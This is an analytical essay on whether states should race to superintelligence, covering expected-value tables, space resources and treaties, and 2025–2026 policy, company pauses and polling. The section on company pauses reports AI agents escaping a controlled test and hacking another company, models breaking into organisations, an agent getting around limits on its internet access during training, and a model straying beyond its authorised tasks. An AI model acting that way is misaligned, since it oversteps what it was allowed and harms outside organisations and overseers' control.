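For now, a state that can detect a rival's crash programme early does not need to race before that programme begins. With two years' warning and the ability to restart its own programme in six months, it would risk little by waiting. Waiting would be much riskier if the rival could overtake it within months of the first visible sign. In the meantime, the state can improve its position by protecting its AI systems from theft and maintaining its supply of chips and power. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that the United States can keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

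Racing early could also provoke the competition it is meant to win. If the Chinese government has not yet decided to race, phrases such as "eternal 1991" would give it reason to think that the United States is seeking permanent dominance.

### When racing preserves more options

The choice that preserves more options is the one more likely to avoid both an existential disaster and a permanent tyranny under either side. In the worked case at the start, racing raises a state's chance of leading from 50% to 80%. Suppose its own victory has a 5% chance of ending in permanent tyranny if it shows restraint. The table shows how high the chance of permanent tyranny after a rival's victory must be for racing to preserve more options.

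| Effect on the risk of catastrophe | Racing leaves the risk of tyranny at home at 5% | Racing raises the risk of tyranny at home to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Racing carries 15%, restraint 5% | 36% | 58% |
| The winner spends part of its lead on safety, so racing carries 10%, restraint 5% | 21% | 46% |
| The rival races regardless, so racing carries 15%, restraint 13% | 12% | 38% |

These thresholds rest on the assumption that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction. If life under such a regime would still have considerable value, the chance of tyranny would have to be higher to justify racing.

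Racing is therefore the better way to preserve options if one believes that a rival's victory would probably lead to worldwide rule that nobody could end, that the state's own leaders would keep control of their AI and remain answerable to their citizens, and that the rival will race regardless. Racing is harder to defend if other countries could resist the winner, if the leading state would not use its lead to improve safety, or if the rival is undecided and would hold back as long as the other side did.

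## 2020 to 2026: how off-world industry and settlement change the comparison

The comparison between racing and restraint has so far assumed a fixed amount of resources, but mining, energy collection, computing and manufacturing beyond Earth could make that amount billions of times larger. Rivals might then find it easier to share, because each could have far more than it has today. But the state that expanded first might also gain a permanent lead.

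### What exists and what people project

The global space economy reached $686 billion in 2025, according to The Space Review's *Two futures on the Moon*, and nearly 80% of it was commercial. Most of that money comes from services to people on Earth, such as satellite communications and navigation. Launches have become much cheaper. The Space Shuttle cost more than $50,000 per kilogram carried into orbit, while SpaceX's Falcon 9 costs roughly $3,000 to $4,000 at its list price. Bringing material back is still extremely expensive. NASA spent about $1 billion on a mission that returned some 120 grams of an asteroid in 2023.

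The United States and China both plan bases near the Moon's south pole, but neither has built one. China's target for a permanent presence on the Moon is 2049, according to Duchaine, in *Could a 500-year-old treaty hold the key to peace in space?*

Several companies also want to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight can be almost constant. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one of Nvidia's AI chips. Google plans to test two satellites in 2027. It thinks orbital data centres could become competitive if launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram, which it considers possible by the mid-2030s. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. These are experiments and plans, and they all depend on hardware built on Earth.

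AI could change this if it automated both research and manufacturing. Robots could then build factories that made more robots, first on Earth and later with material mined in space. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts, and the Earth intercepts about 10,000 times as much as people use. Today's energy use would therefore have to double about 44 times to equal the Sun's output.

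Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that countries have doubled their economic output roughly every 30 years. If energy use doubled at that rate, 44 doublings would take about 1,300 years. Forethought estimates that after AGI, the stock of machines and factories might double in about a year. If energy use doubled that fast, 44 doublings would take about 44 years. Nobody knows whether such growth could continue through 44 doublings, and most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

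Carl Shulman, who worked on the 2013 race model, has calculated that capturing about 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide roughly a million watts per person. A human brain uses 20 watts, so computers as efficient as brains could give each person the equivalent of 50,000 minds working around the clock. Using most of the Sun's output would multiply that figure by a billion or more.

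Waste heat would give a growing economy a reason to move off the Earth. If people used 100 times as much energy as today, from a source such as nuclear fusion, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 1°C. Energy use would reach that level in about 156 years if it grew 3% a year, and in less than seven years if it doubled every year.

### When there is enough to share

The American engineer Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, argued in a 2018 talk, "Paretotopian Goal Alignment", that such growth would change rivals' incentives. If the total is about to become thousands or millions of times larger, each side gains far more from the growth than from a larger share. Trying to take everything adds little and puts the whole gain at risk.

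How little a country gains by getting all of the energy instead of half depends on how much people value each further increase. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling is worth the same, so going from one unit of energy to two is as good as going from a million to two million. A two-billionfold increase over the sunlight that now reaches the Earth is about 31 doublings. A country that received half of that energy would get 30 of them, or about 97% of the value. On a linear scale, every unit is worth the same, so half the energy would provide 50% of the value.

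If the rival would leave the state half of everything, then v, the value of a rival-led future, is 0.97 on the logarithmic scale. With the numbers in the worked case, racing is worth 0.845 and restraint 0.936, so restraint is better. On the linear scale v is 0.5, and racing is better because it is worth 0.765 and restraint 0.713.

Restraint is the better choice in that case whenever v is above about 0.67, so much smaller shares can also be enough:

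| Share the rival would leave | v, logarithmic | Better choice | v, linear | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.97 | Restraint | 0.5 | Racing |
| 10% | 0.89 | Restraint | 0.1 | Racing |
| 1% | 0.78 | Restraint | 0.01 | Racing |
| 0.01% | 0.57 | Racing | 0.0001 | Racing |

On the logarithmic scale, even one thousandth of the gain would be enough to favour restraint.

This calculation values a future only by the energy a country receives, so it sets both extinction and receiving no share at zero. But people who received nothing from space would still be alive, and might still have the Earth and its sunlight. If that life were worth as much as the entire gain from space, a half share would give a v of 0.75 even on the linear scale, and restraint would be better.

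The calculation also assumes that the state would keep everything if it led, while its rival would share. If the two sides instead agreed to hold back and split the gain equally, whoever led, the agreement would be worth 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.92 to the state on the logarithmic scale. A winner-take-all race that the state had an 80% chance of winning would be worth 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.

On the linear scale, the equal split is worth only 0.475, so the stronger state would refuse it. But it could accept a split that gave it 75%, which is worth 0.71. The weaker state would also gain, because its 25% is worth 0.24, while the race is worth only 0.17 to it. Both do better because the agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 5%, so even rivals with linear values can gain from bargaining.

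The logarithmic scale probably fits personal comfort better, since a second house adds less to most people's lives than the first. The linear scale fits the aim of having as many good lives as possible, as in Bostrom's argument about delayed settlement. But someone who counts lives impartially does not mind whose citizens they are, so v could be high even if the state itself received nothing. The linear case for racing is therefore strongest for people who want their own country's way of life to fill as much of space as possible and who see little value in the rival's.

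### Status, security and broken promises

The philosopher Tyssedal objects that status and security would remain scarce even amid abundance. Only one country can be the most powerful, however rich the others become. A government that cares most about its rank would gain nothing from growth that left the ranking unchanged.

Security is the more serious problem, because a country's safety depends on its strength relative to its rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese economy growing by 100%. If they began at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. The United States could then easily overwhelm China, even though China's economy would have grown more than a thousandfold.

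A share is worth little if a stronger country can take it back. Suppose a rival promises the state half of the gain but might leave it with nothing. On the logarithmic scale, v is then 0.97 times the chance that the rival keeps its promise. If that chance is less than about 69%, v falls below 0.67 and racing becomes the better choice.

Even a group of countries that shared fairly with each other might not stay together. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the world economy. If 51 can trade among themselves and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to exclude anyone. Forethought thinks this foresight would be a weak safeguard if an ideology held the group together, or if AI let its members make promises they could not break.

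An online post, *On owning galaxies*, goes further and rejects the idea that today's property rights would survive superintelligence. One reader replied that an AI that escaped human control would leave nobody with anything, but one that followed its developer's instructions might uphold existing claims, because nobody had told it to redistribute them. This is a reasonable possibility, but a country's share would then depend on what the winner's AI had been told to do.

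The promise would be easier to trust if each side could still punish the other for breaking it, so rivals have a better chance of agreeing on shares before either has pulled far ahead. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a guide from an organisation that advises people on socially useful careers, similarly recommends deciding in advance how to allocate property in space and restrict weapons there. It describes this as more promising than delaying risky activities, which may require more cooperation than governments can manage.

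### What the first to expand could keep

In 2002 the American strategist Everett Dolman wrote that control of low Earth orbit leads to control of the Earth, and that "who dominates Terra determines the destiny of humankind". *The Decade Space Stops Being Hard* (2026), from the investment firm General Catalyst, quotes this as a call to action, which the firm has an interest in making. The more careful argument is about economic growth and does not require an attack.

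If two economies both grow by 3% a year, their relative size never changes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, more output buys more workers, and growth itself may speed up. Forethought illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the speed of growth. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and the other at 40, and k is 0.001, so that the first grows at 6% a year to begin with and the second at 4%. After 15 years, the first has reached 600 and the second only 100. The leader's share has risen from 60% to 86%, and a year later it is 93%. (The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of any real growth.)

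Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow together. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, so the other countries would outgrow it if they traded without it. Forethought thinks AI could raise the United States' share above half, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

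Copying is the harder obstacle, and it helped Japan and China catch up in the twentieth century. AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so new kinds of robots might first appear in Germany even if American AI designed them. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Such an effort would sacrifice profitable trade and make other democracies poorer, and many Americans would oppose it.

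A country could make a temporary technological lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Suppose better technology gives one country 90% of world output. On Earth, the others would eventually catch up as progress slowed. But if that country had meanwhile claimed 90% of the solar system's energy and materials, the others could match its technology and still have only a tenth of the resources.

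It is less clear whether space would also enlarge a lead. A country with 60% of world output might claim 60% of the new resources, or more than 90% if going first gives a large advantage. Forethought has discussed several possible advantages of going first, including scarce orbital positions, more chances to learn from failure, and material already in space that doesn't need to be launched from Earth. It suggests that these advantages could affect a bargain between the United States and China even if a space race never happens.

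A country losing on Earth might also try to overtake the leader in space. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, another online post, argues that whoever owned a Dyson swarm, a vast group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would control the future whatever happened on Earth. A weaker power might build one first if it already had mines and factories in space while its rivals were busy competing on Earth.

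One reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* replied that most of the necessary technology does not exist. Developing it would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could hide. Sending power and data between planets is also difficult, which makes permanent control by one country less likely. These are good reasons to doubt a surprise victory, though they are weaker once AI has automated research and manufacturing.

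The physical limits seem to allow very fast expansion. "Eternity in Six Hours" (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, describes a scheme in which robots mine the planet Mercury and turn it into solar collectors, which power more mining. Each round supplies energy for a larger one, so Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that the robots could take Mercury apart in about 31 years. About six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch probes towards every reachable galaxy.

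These calculations assume machines that can copy themselves and still work after journeys of millions of years or longer. If the calculations are roughly right, a state that started a decade late might find the solar system already occupied. The pressure to start early comes almost entirely from the fear that someone else will, since the expansion of the universe carries less than a billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year.

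If that fear is justified, v could be very low even without a war or a world dictator, because the rival could take what nobody owned. This strengthens the argument for competing, but China has as much reason to fear American expansion as the United States has to fear China's. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even a dominant democracy could become autocratic, and recommends preventing any single country from becoming dominant.

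### The Outer Space Treaty and national leadership

The main law on these questions is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies, and national claims of sovereignty over any part of space. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) calls the treaty deeply aspirational but weakly enforced. A country can also leave it with a year's notice.

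The treaty is also unclear about resources. It bans "national appropriation", including through use, but lawyers disagree about what this covers. *Star Wars*, from the British think tank Common Wealth, raises the question of whether the ban applies to companies as well as states, and whether someone may own material after removing it from the ground. It reports that until recently the usual answer was that nobody could own the land or the resources. However, a 2015 American law gives US citizens rights to what they extract.

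The United States has tried to spread its interpretation through the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles it launched with seven other countries in 2020. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. A commentary from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that extraction implies some form of ownership, which the treaty clearly rules out for celestial bodies. It adds that the accords cannot work well without China and Russia, which have declined to join.

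Neither set of rules deals with sunlight, the largest resource. A country could surround the Sun with solar collectors without claiming any land, and the treaty does not limit how much sunlight it could take.

The Space Review article nevertheless argues that the accords show why American leadership is necessary. They had 70 signatories by July 2026, while China and Russia were building a separate framework for their own lunar research station. The article argues that a new treaty protecting freedom would need the consent of governments that do not want one. A leading country can instead establish good practices with its partners, and these may become the rules everyone expects. For this reason, the article calls space superiority a "moral duty."

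This argument has some force because early practice can become law. But China could use the same reasoning to set rules that suited it, and two incompatible sets of rules might raise the risk of a clash. Seeking superiority can also provoke attacks. The same article describes documents, published in July 2026, in which Chinese and Russian defence researchers discussed how to jam, hack and destroy SpaceX's Starlink satellites. It presents the plan as proof of hostile intent, though the researchers described the network as a "space blockade".

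Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, contrasts the treaty's description of space as the "province of all mankind" with an American official's statement that space is not a "global commons". Duchaine argues that space exploration could stabilize or destabilize relations between great powers, depending on which resources they think are scarce. The energy figures suggest abundance over the long run, but the best sites on the Moon and the most useful orbits are limited now, and governments will compete for those first.

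### Dividing space in advance

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published a detailed proposal for sharing space as part of *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course of action instead of predicting one. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. The main text deals with AI policy, and an epilogue and a supplement discuss how to divide the universe. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote a small part of the scenario, says the group moved this discussion out of the main text because it feared that officials in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange.

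The epilogue proposes giving everyone tickets to a share of space, which they could keep or sell. Settlers would have to follow universal rules, including bans on slavery and torture. According to the supplement, if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the most dangerous years trying to gain power instead of cooperating to reduce risk. Guaranteed shares would raise v by giving both countries less to fear from losing.

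Selling the tickets could undo much of this. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply and a few people gained control of the companies. People who are wealthy when AGI arrives could similarly gain permanent control over much of space. The supplement considers a waiting period before people may sell, and releasing only part of the resources at first, with more after a century and after a millennium. A slow release would also let later generations correct a bad allocation.

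Readers of *AI 2040* raised other objections. One doubted that anyone on Earth could afford to buy many of the tickets, and did not want to hand large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. Another replied that agreements to live and let live have worked better than religious wars, and that settlers' beliefs would probably change over a few hundred years. A third pointed out that believers could ask their AI systems to keep them faithful forever. One of the scenario's writers hoped that sufficiently wise AI could solve such problems, but admitted that making AI that wise might be very difficult.

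Someone would also have to enforce the rules over enormous distances. If one galaxy attacked another, neighbouring galaxies might not know for millions of years. The supplement suggests that every probe carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea, describing a nightwatchman that would remain stronger than anyone else in its star system and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It would also prevent colonists from creating vast amounts of suffering or triggering any physical disaster that could spread between stars.

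Forethought considers such measures necessary because there would be so many settlements. If each of ten billion star systems had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster that could spread everywhere, at least one disaster would be almost certain.

This proposal would be a kind of lock-in. A badly written code could prevent moral progress, and a fault shared by every copy could endanger all the colonies at once. Forethought acknowledges these dangers and says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only a narrow set of rules. It suggests delaying the first probes until people have thought carefully about those rules. This seems sensible because humanity would lose very little by waiting, but it works only if every state that can launch a probe agrees to wait.

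### Settlement as insurance

People also argue that settling space would protect humanity if something destroyed Earth. A colony would do this only if it could survive without supplies from Earth, including medicines, machine parts and computer chips. No existing settlement is close to self-sufficient, and the crew of the International Space Station depend on regular deliveries.

A self-sufficient colony on Mars would probably survive an asteroid impact, nuclear winter or giant volcanic eruption on Earth. It might also survive an engineered pandemic, since the journey takes months and an infected crew would usually fall ill on the way. But even a badly damaged Earth would still have air, water and normal gravity, so well-stocked refuges there could give some of the same protection much sooner and more cheaply.

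The benefit of settling a second world depends on whether one disaster could destroy both. Suppose each world has a 10% chance per century of a disaster that destroys it alone, and a 5% chance of one that destroys every settlement. With one world, the chance of extinction is 14.5%. With two, it falls to about 6%. A third would reduce it only to about 5.1%, and adding more could never bring it below 5%.

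Distance would probably not protect off-world colonies from a hostile superintelligence. Radio signals reach Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, and colonists there would depend on computers for their air. An AI that wanted more energy and materials would also have reason to expand across the solar system, and Armstrong and Sandberg's figures suggest that it could do so within decades. A colony might, however, survive if a less capable AI helped someone release a virus on Earth.

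This greatly limits what settlement could achieve. On Ord's figures, a colony that gave perfect protection against engineered pandemics would remove about three percentage points of risk this century, but would not reduce the ten points from AI. Wanting a colony as insurance is also not a good reason to race to superintelligence. If humanity needs superintelligence to build the colony quickly, it must survive the main danger before the colony can offer any protection.

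The American political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make humanity less safe. He points out that the rockets used to reach space can also carry nuclear warheads between continents, so space technology has already increased the danger of nuclear war. A larger space industry would bring more powerful weapons. A country that could steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. A rocky asteroid a kilometre across, arriving at 20 kilometres per second, would release about 70,000 megatons of energy, many times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons.

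Deudney also expects settlers on different worlds to grow apart until they have little in common and few reasons to trust one another. Wars between them could then be more destructive than any on Earth. Governments might try to prevent this by creating a single authority powerful enough to control every world, but it could become a tyranny. He would put off large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future and use space for arms control and protecting the Earth.

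Great distances might instead make colonies hard to conquer, and so less likely to fight. That is more plausible for colonies around distant stars than for the Earth, the Moon and Mars, which are close enough to threaten each other. Deudney also does not need to show that such wars are likely. In the example above, a second world reduces the chance of extinction from 14.5% to about 6%, but humanity would be worse off if settling it raised the risk of a disaster that destroyed both worlds from 5% to more than about 13.6%.

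## 2025 to December 2026: how governments, AI companies and the public have weighed the two

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race*, its plan for American AI policy. The plan describes a contest for global dominance and does not mention human extinction. It predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also recommends research into how AI systems work and how to control them, mainly because armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems.

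The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, put safety first. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely, as well as strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser. The 30-word statement made no exception for a country whose rival carried on, and it left open how the ban would be enforced.

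### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026 employees of AI companies issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Amodei published an essay with a similar title, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to take the first of these steps on its own.

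Amodei had previously argued that democracies should lead in AI. According to enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, a Greek summary of a report in *The Guardian*, he accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation but still wanted democracies to keep as much of their lead as possible. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so he was asking China to help slow AI down on terms that would keep China behind.

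Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported Amodei, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a law to ban superintelligence. Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). That same week, he called the fear that AI could wipe out humanity a fraud.

At the end of September, Trump and a group of technology executives agreed on voluntary safety measures. elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that these included independent evaluations of AI models and regular meetings on good practice, but no new binding federal rules. The agreement did not commit anyone to developing AI more slowly.

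### What the companies' pauses show

OpenAI and Anthropic had already stopped some of their work. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. Its September account, *Path to Astra*, adds that it delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

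Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

In September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The company stopped that training run and, the Press Trust of India reported, said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that it also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

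These decisions show that a pause is possible despite competition, since two of the leading companies stopped valuable work without first getting their rivals to do the same. But the August pauses were partial and lasted only weeks, and OpenAI began releasing a powerful new model, GPT-6 Astra, within days of restarting its largest run. The September incident also suggests that the first pause did not solve the problem.

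The companies may have been protecting themselves as well as everyone else. An AI company whose agents hack other businesses can expect lawsuits, lost customers and investigations, so it has a reason to stop even if its rivals carry on. It has a much weaker commercial reason to stop if its products work well and the danger is a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe several years later.

A country with a long lead also loses little by pausing briefly. The pauses therefore don't show whether a company would stop for a year, or whether a government would let it stop that long when a foreign competitor was close behind.

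### From Washington to Shenzhen

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. The United States then announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) explains that the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks are only about superintelligence in the sense used here.

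In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented cooperation and competition as parts of the same policy, arguing that the two countries had to cooperate to prevent accidents and misunderstandings but still had fundamental differences. Mint reports that the dialogue covers safety, risk management, model testing and human oversight of critical decisions.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both wanted moderate safety regulations.

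The Chinese account was less specific. According to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This covers all AI, not just military systems, but it is a proposal, not a report of an agreement. The two accounts are compatible, but only Bessent's contains a commitment about military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included that commitment.

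An earlier agreement was narrower and clearer. In November 2024 the White House announced in writing that Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version extends human involvement to every military decision, but "involved" could mean anything from an officer studying the evidence and choosing each target to an officer having ten seconds to approve a target that a machine chose.

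Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. The United States has similar ambitions. On 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

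None of this commits either country to slowing its AI development. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and insisted that the United States had to stay ahead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the new limits also cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent.

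The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar distinction during the Cold War. The hotline they set up in 1963 let their leaders communicate in a crisis, but it did not limit the number of missiles either side could build. An incident channel for AI could likewise stop one side from mistaking a runaway hacking agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not give researchers more time to find out whether the next generation of AI can be controlled.

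An agreement to manage incidents can even strengthen the case for racing. In the worked case at the start, racing is better if v, the value of a rival-led future, is below about 0.67. If an agreement reduced the risk from racing from 15% to 12% and changed nothing else, that threshold would rise to about 0.77. The agreement would still be worth having because it would make the world safer if the race continues, but governments that sign it may feel less need to slow down.

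### China's warnings and its refusal to slow down

On 16 November, shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published a warning about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very rapidly. The article said AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

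The article did not call for slower development, and it may represent only the journal's view. Some Chinese readers also understand the term as a looser "intelligence burst". The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If so, they could support rules to prevent accidents and still see little reason not to build more capable systems.

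Chinese officials had already combined concern about AI with hostility to an American-led slowdown. On 14 September a standards body noted in an updated safety framework a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", where AI helps build better AI, and said that the speed and direction of progress might exceed human control. On the same day the state-owned *China Daily* called the American executives' proposal a "self-serving" attempt to preserve their country's dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The Foreign Ministry accused the executives of fearmongering.

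Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told *The Guardian* that China would not accept a slowdown on American companies' terms because it regards AI as essential to national sovereignty. Gabriel Wagner, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia, thought Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might suppose. Both could be right, since China may fear the same accidents as Amodei while objecting to a plan that combines a slower pace with limits on its access to chips. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan.

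*China Daily* left room for a different agreement. It complained that a global framework without China would not be global, and said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. This is a reason to negotiate with China before settling the terms, but it does not show that Beijing would agree to slow down, even on equal terms.

In late November, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* dismissed a *New York Times* opinion article that predicted China too would eventually panic over AI and rein in its companies. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* contrasted China's steady progress with an American debate over whether to "arbitrarily slow" development.

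On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. Wang had helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, so he was already aware of the danger from competing states. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

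### Who has agreed to the risk?

If people have a right not to have others impose a grave danger on them, it matters whether they have accepted that danger. Elections cover many issues, so a vote for leaders who promised to win the AI race doesn't necessarily show that voters accepted the danger, though a democratic government might claim it does. Pollsters have asked Americans about this issue directly.

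The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey alongside its 2025 statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the sample as 2,000 American adults, interviewed from 29 September to 5 October. The institute, which campaigns for a ban, reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes both people who would eventually allow superintelligence and people who never would.

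Other surveys did not depend on a campaign group, and several contrasted caution with speed or leadership. Fox News reported a December 2025 poll of registered voters in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online in the four days to 20 September. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University published the results of a national poll of adults in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

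| Poll | More cautious answer | Faster answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | "Careful" development to manage potential risks: about 80% | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| Quinnipiac | Stop until safety can be evaluated: 30%; slow down: 47% | Keep the same pace: 14%; go faster: 5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, on priorities | More important to develop AI safely and responsibly: 73% | More important to stay ahead of the rest of the world: 23% |
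| Reuters/Ipsos, on pace | Slowing down would be good: 55% | Slowing down would be bad: 13% |
| Politico | Pause to reduce the risks: 48% | Continue: 31% |

Support for caution falls from about 80% when the question is about "careful" development to 48% when it is about a pause. Few people would object to being careful, but a pause requires a definite sacrifice. Goddard (2026) notes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that the Politico question also raised the possibility of falling behind. In that poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, so many people who recognised the danger still did not choose a pause. On the pause question, 22% were undecided, and 61% of the rest wanted to pause.

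The clearest evidence about how wording affects answers comes from an older survey by America's New Majority Project, which asked the same people twice. At first, 19% preferred policies that would develop AI as quickly as possible, and this rose to 33% after pollsters asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. The survey tested only that argument, and people might have moved back if they had then heard about the risk of extinction.

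Polls that mention China do not always find a majority for faster AI development. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that, in a forced choice in April 2026, most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might fall behind. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that most people wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, although they also wanted development to slow down.

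In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% thought safety should take priority over leading the race to innovate, and 69% thought it important to keep competing with China, according to elbalad.news. At least half of respondents therefore gave both answers. The two answers are consistent if those respondents want the US and China to slow down together, but the choices in the table did not include that option.

Polls can ask how important each goal is without making respondents choose between them. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.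 One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, rejected the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

Americans also disagree with their officials about who is ahead. Bessent says the United States obviously is, but in a survey on 22–28 June, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 12% of American adults agreed. Another 36% thought China was more advanced, 18% thought the two were equal, and a third were unsure. Voters who believe China already leads may reject a slowdown for that reason, even though the government considers the belief false.

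These polls weaken any claim that Americans have consented to a race, since the faster answer did not win in any of the choices in the table. They do not show how much risk people would accept. Someone might accept a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction to avoid Chinese dominance but refuse a one-in-ten chance, and a question that gave no probabilities could not distinguish these positions. A majority of Americans also cannot consent on behalf of people in other countries.

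Chinese citizens have fewer ways to object. Fang (2026) claims in *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑* that China has no debate about whether AI could cause extinction and that the authorities would not allow one. The *Qiushi* article, published six weeks later, shows that an official journal may at least raise the danger, but not that citizens are free to debate and oppose the ruling party's policy. Without that freedom, we can infer little from people's silence about whether they accept the risk.

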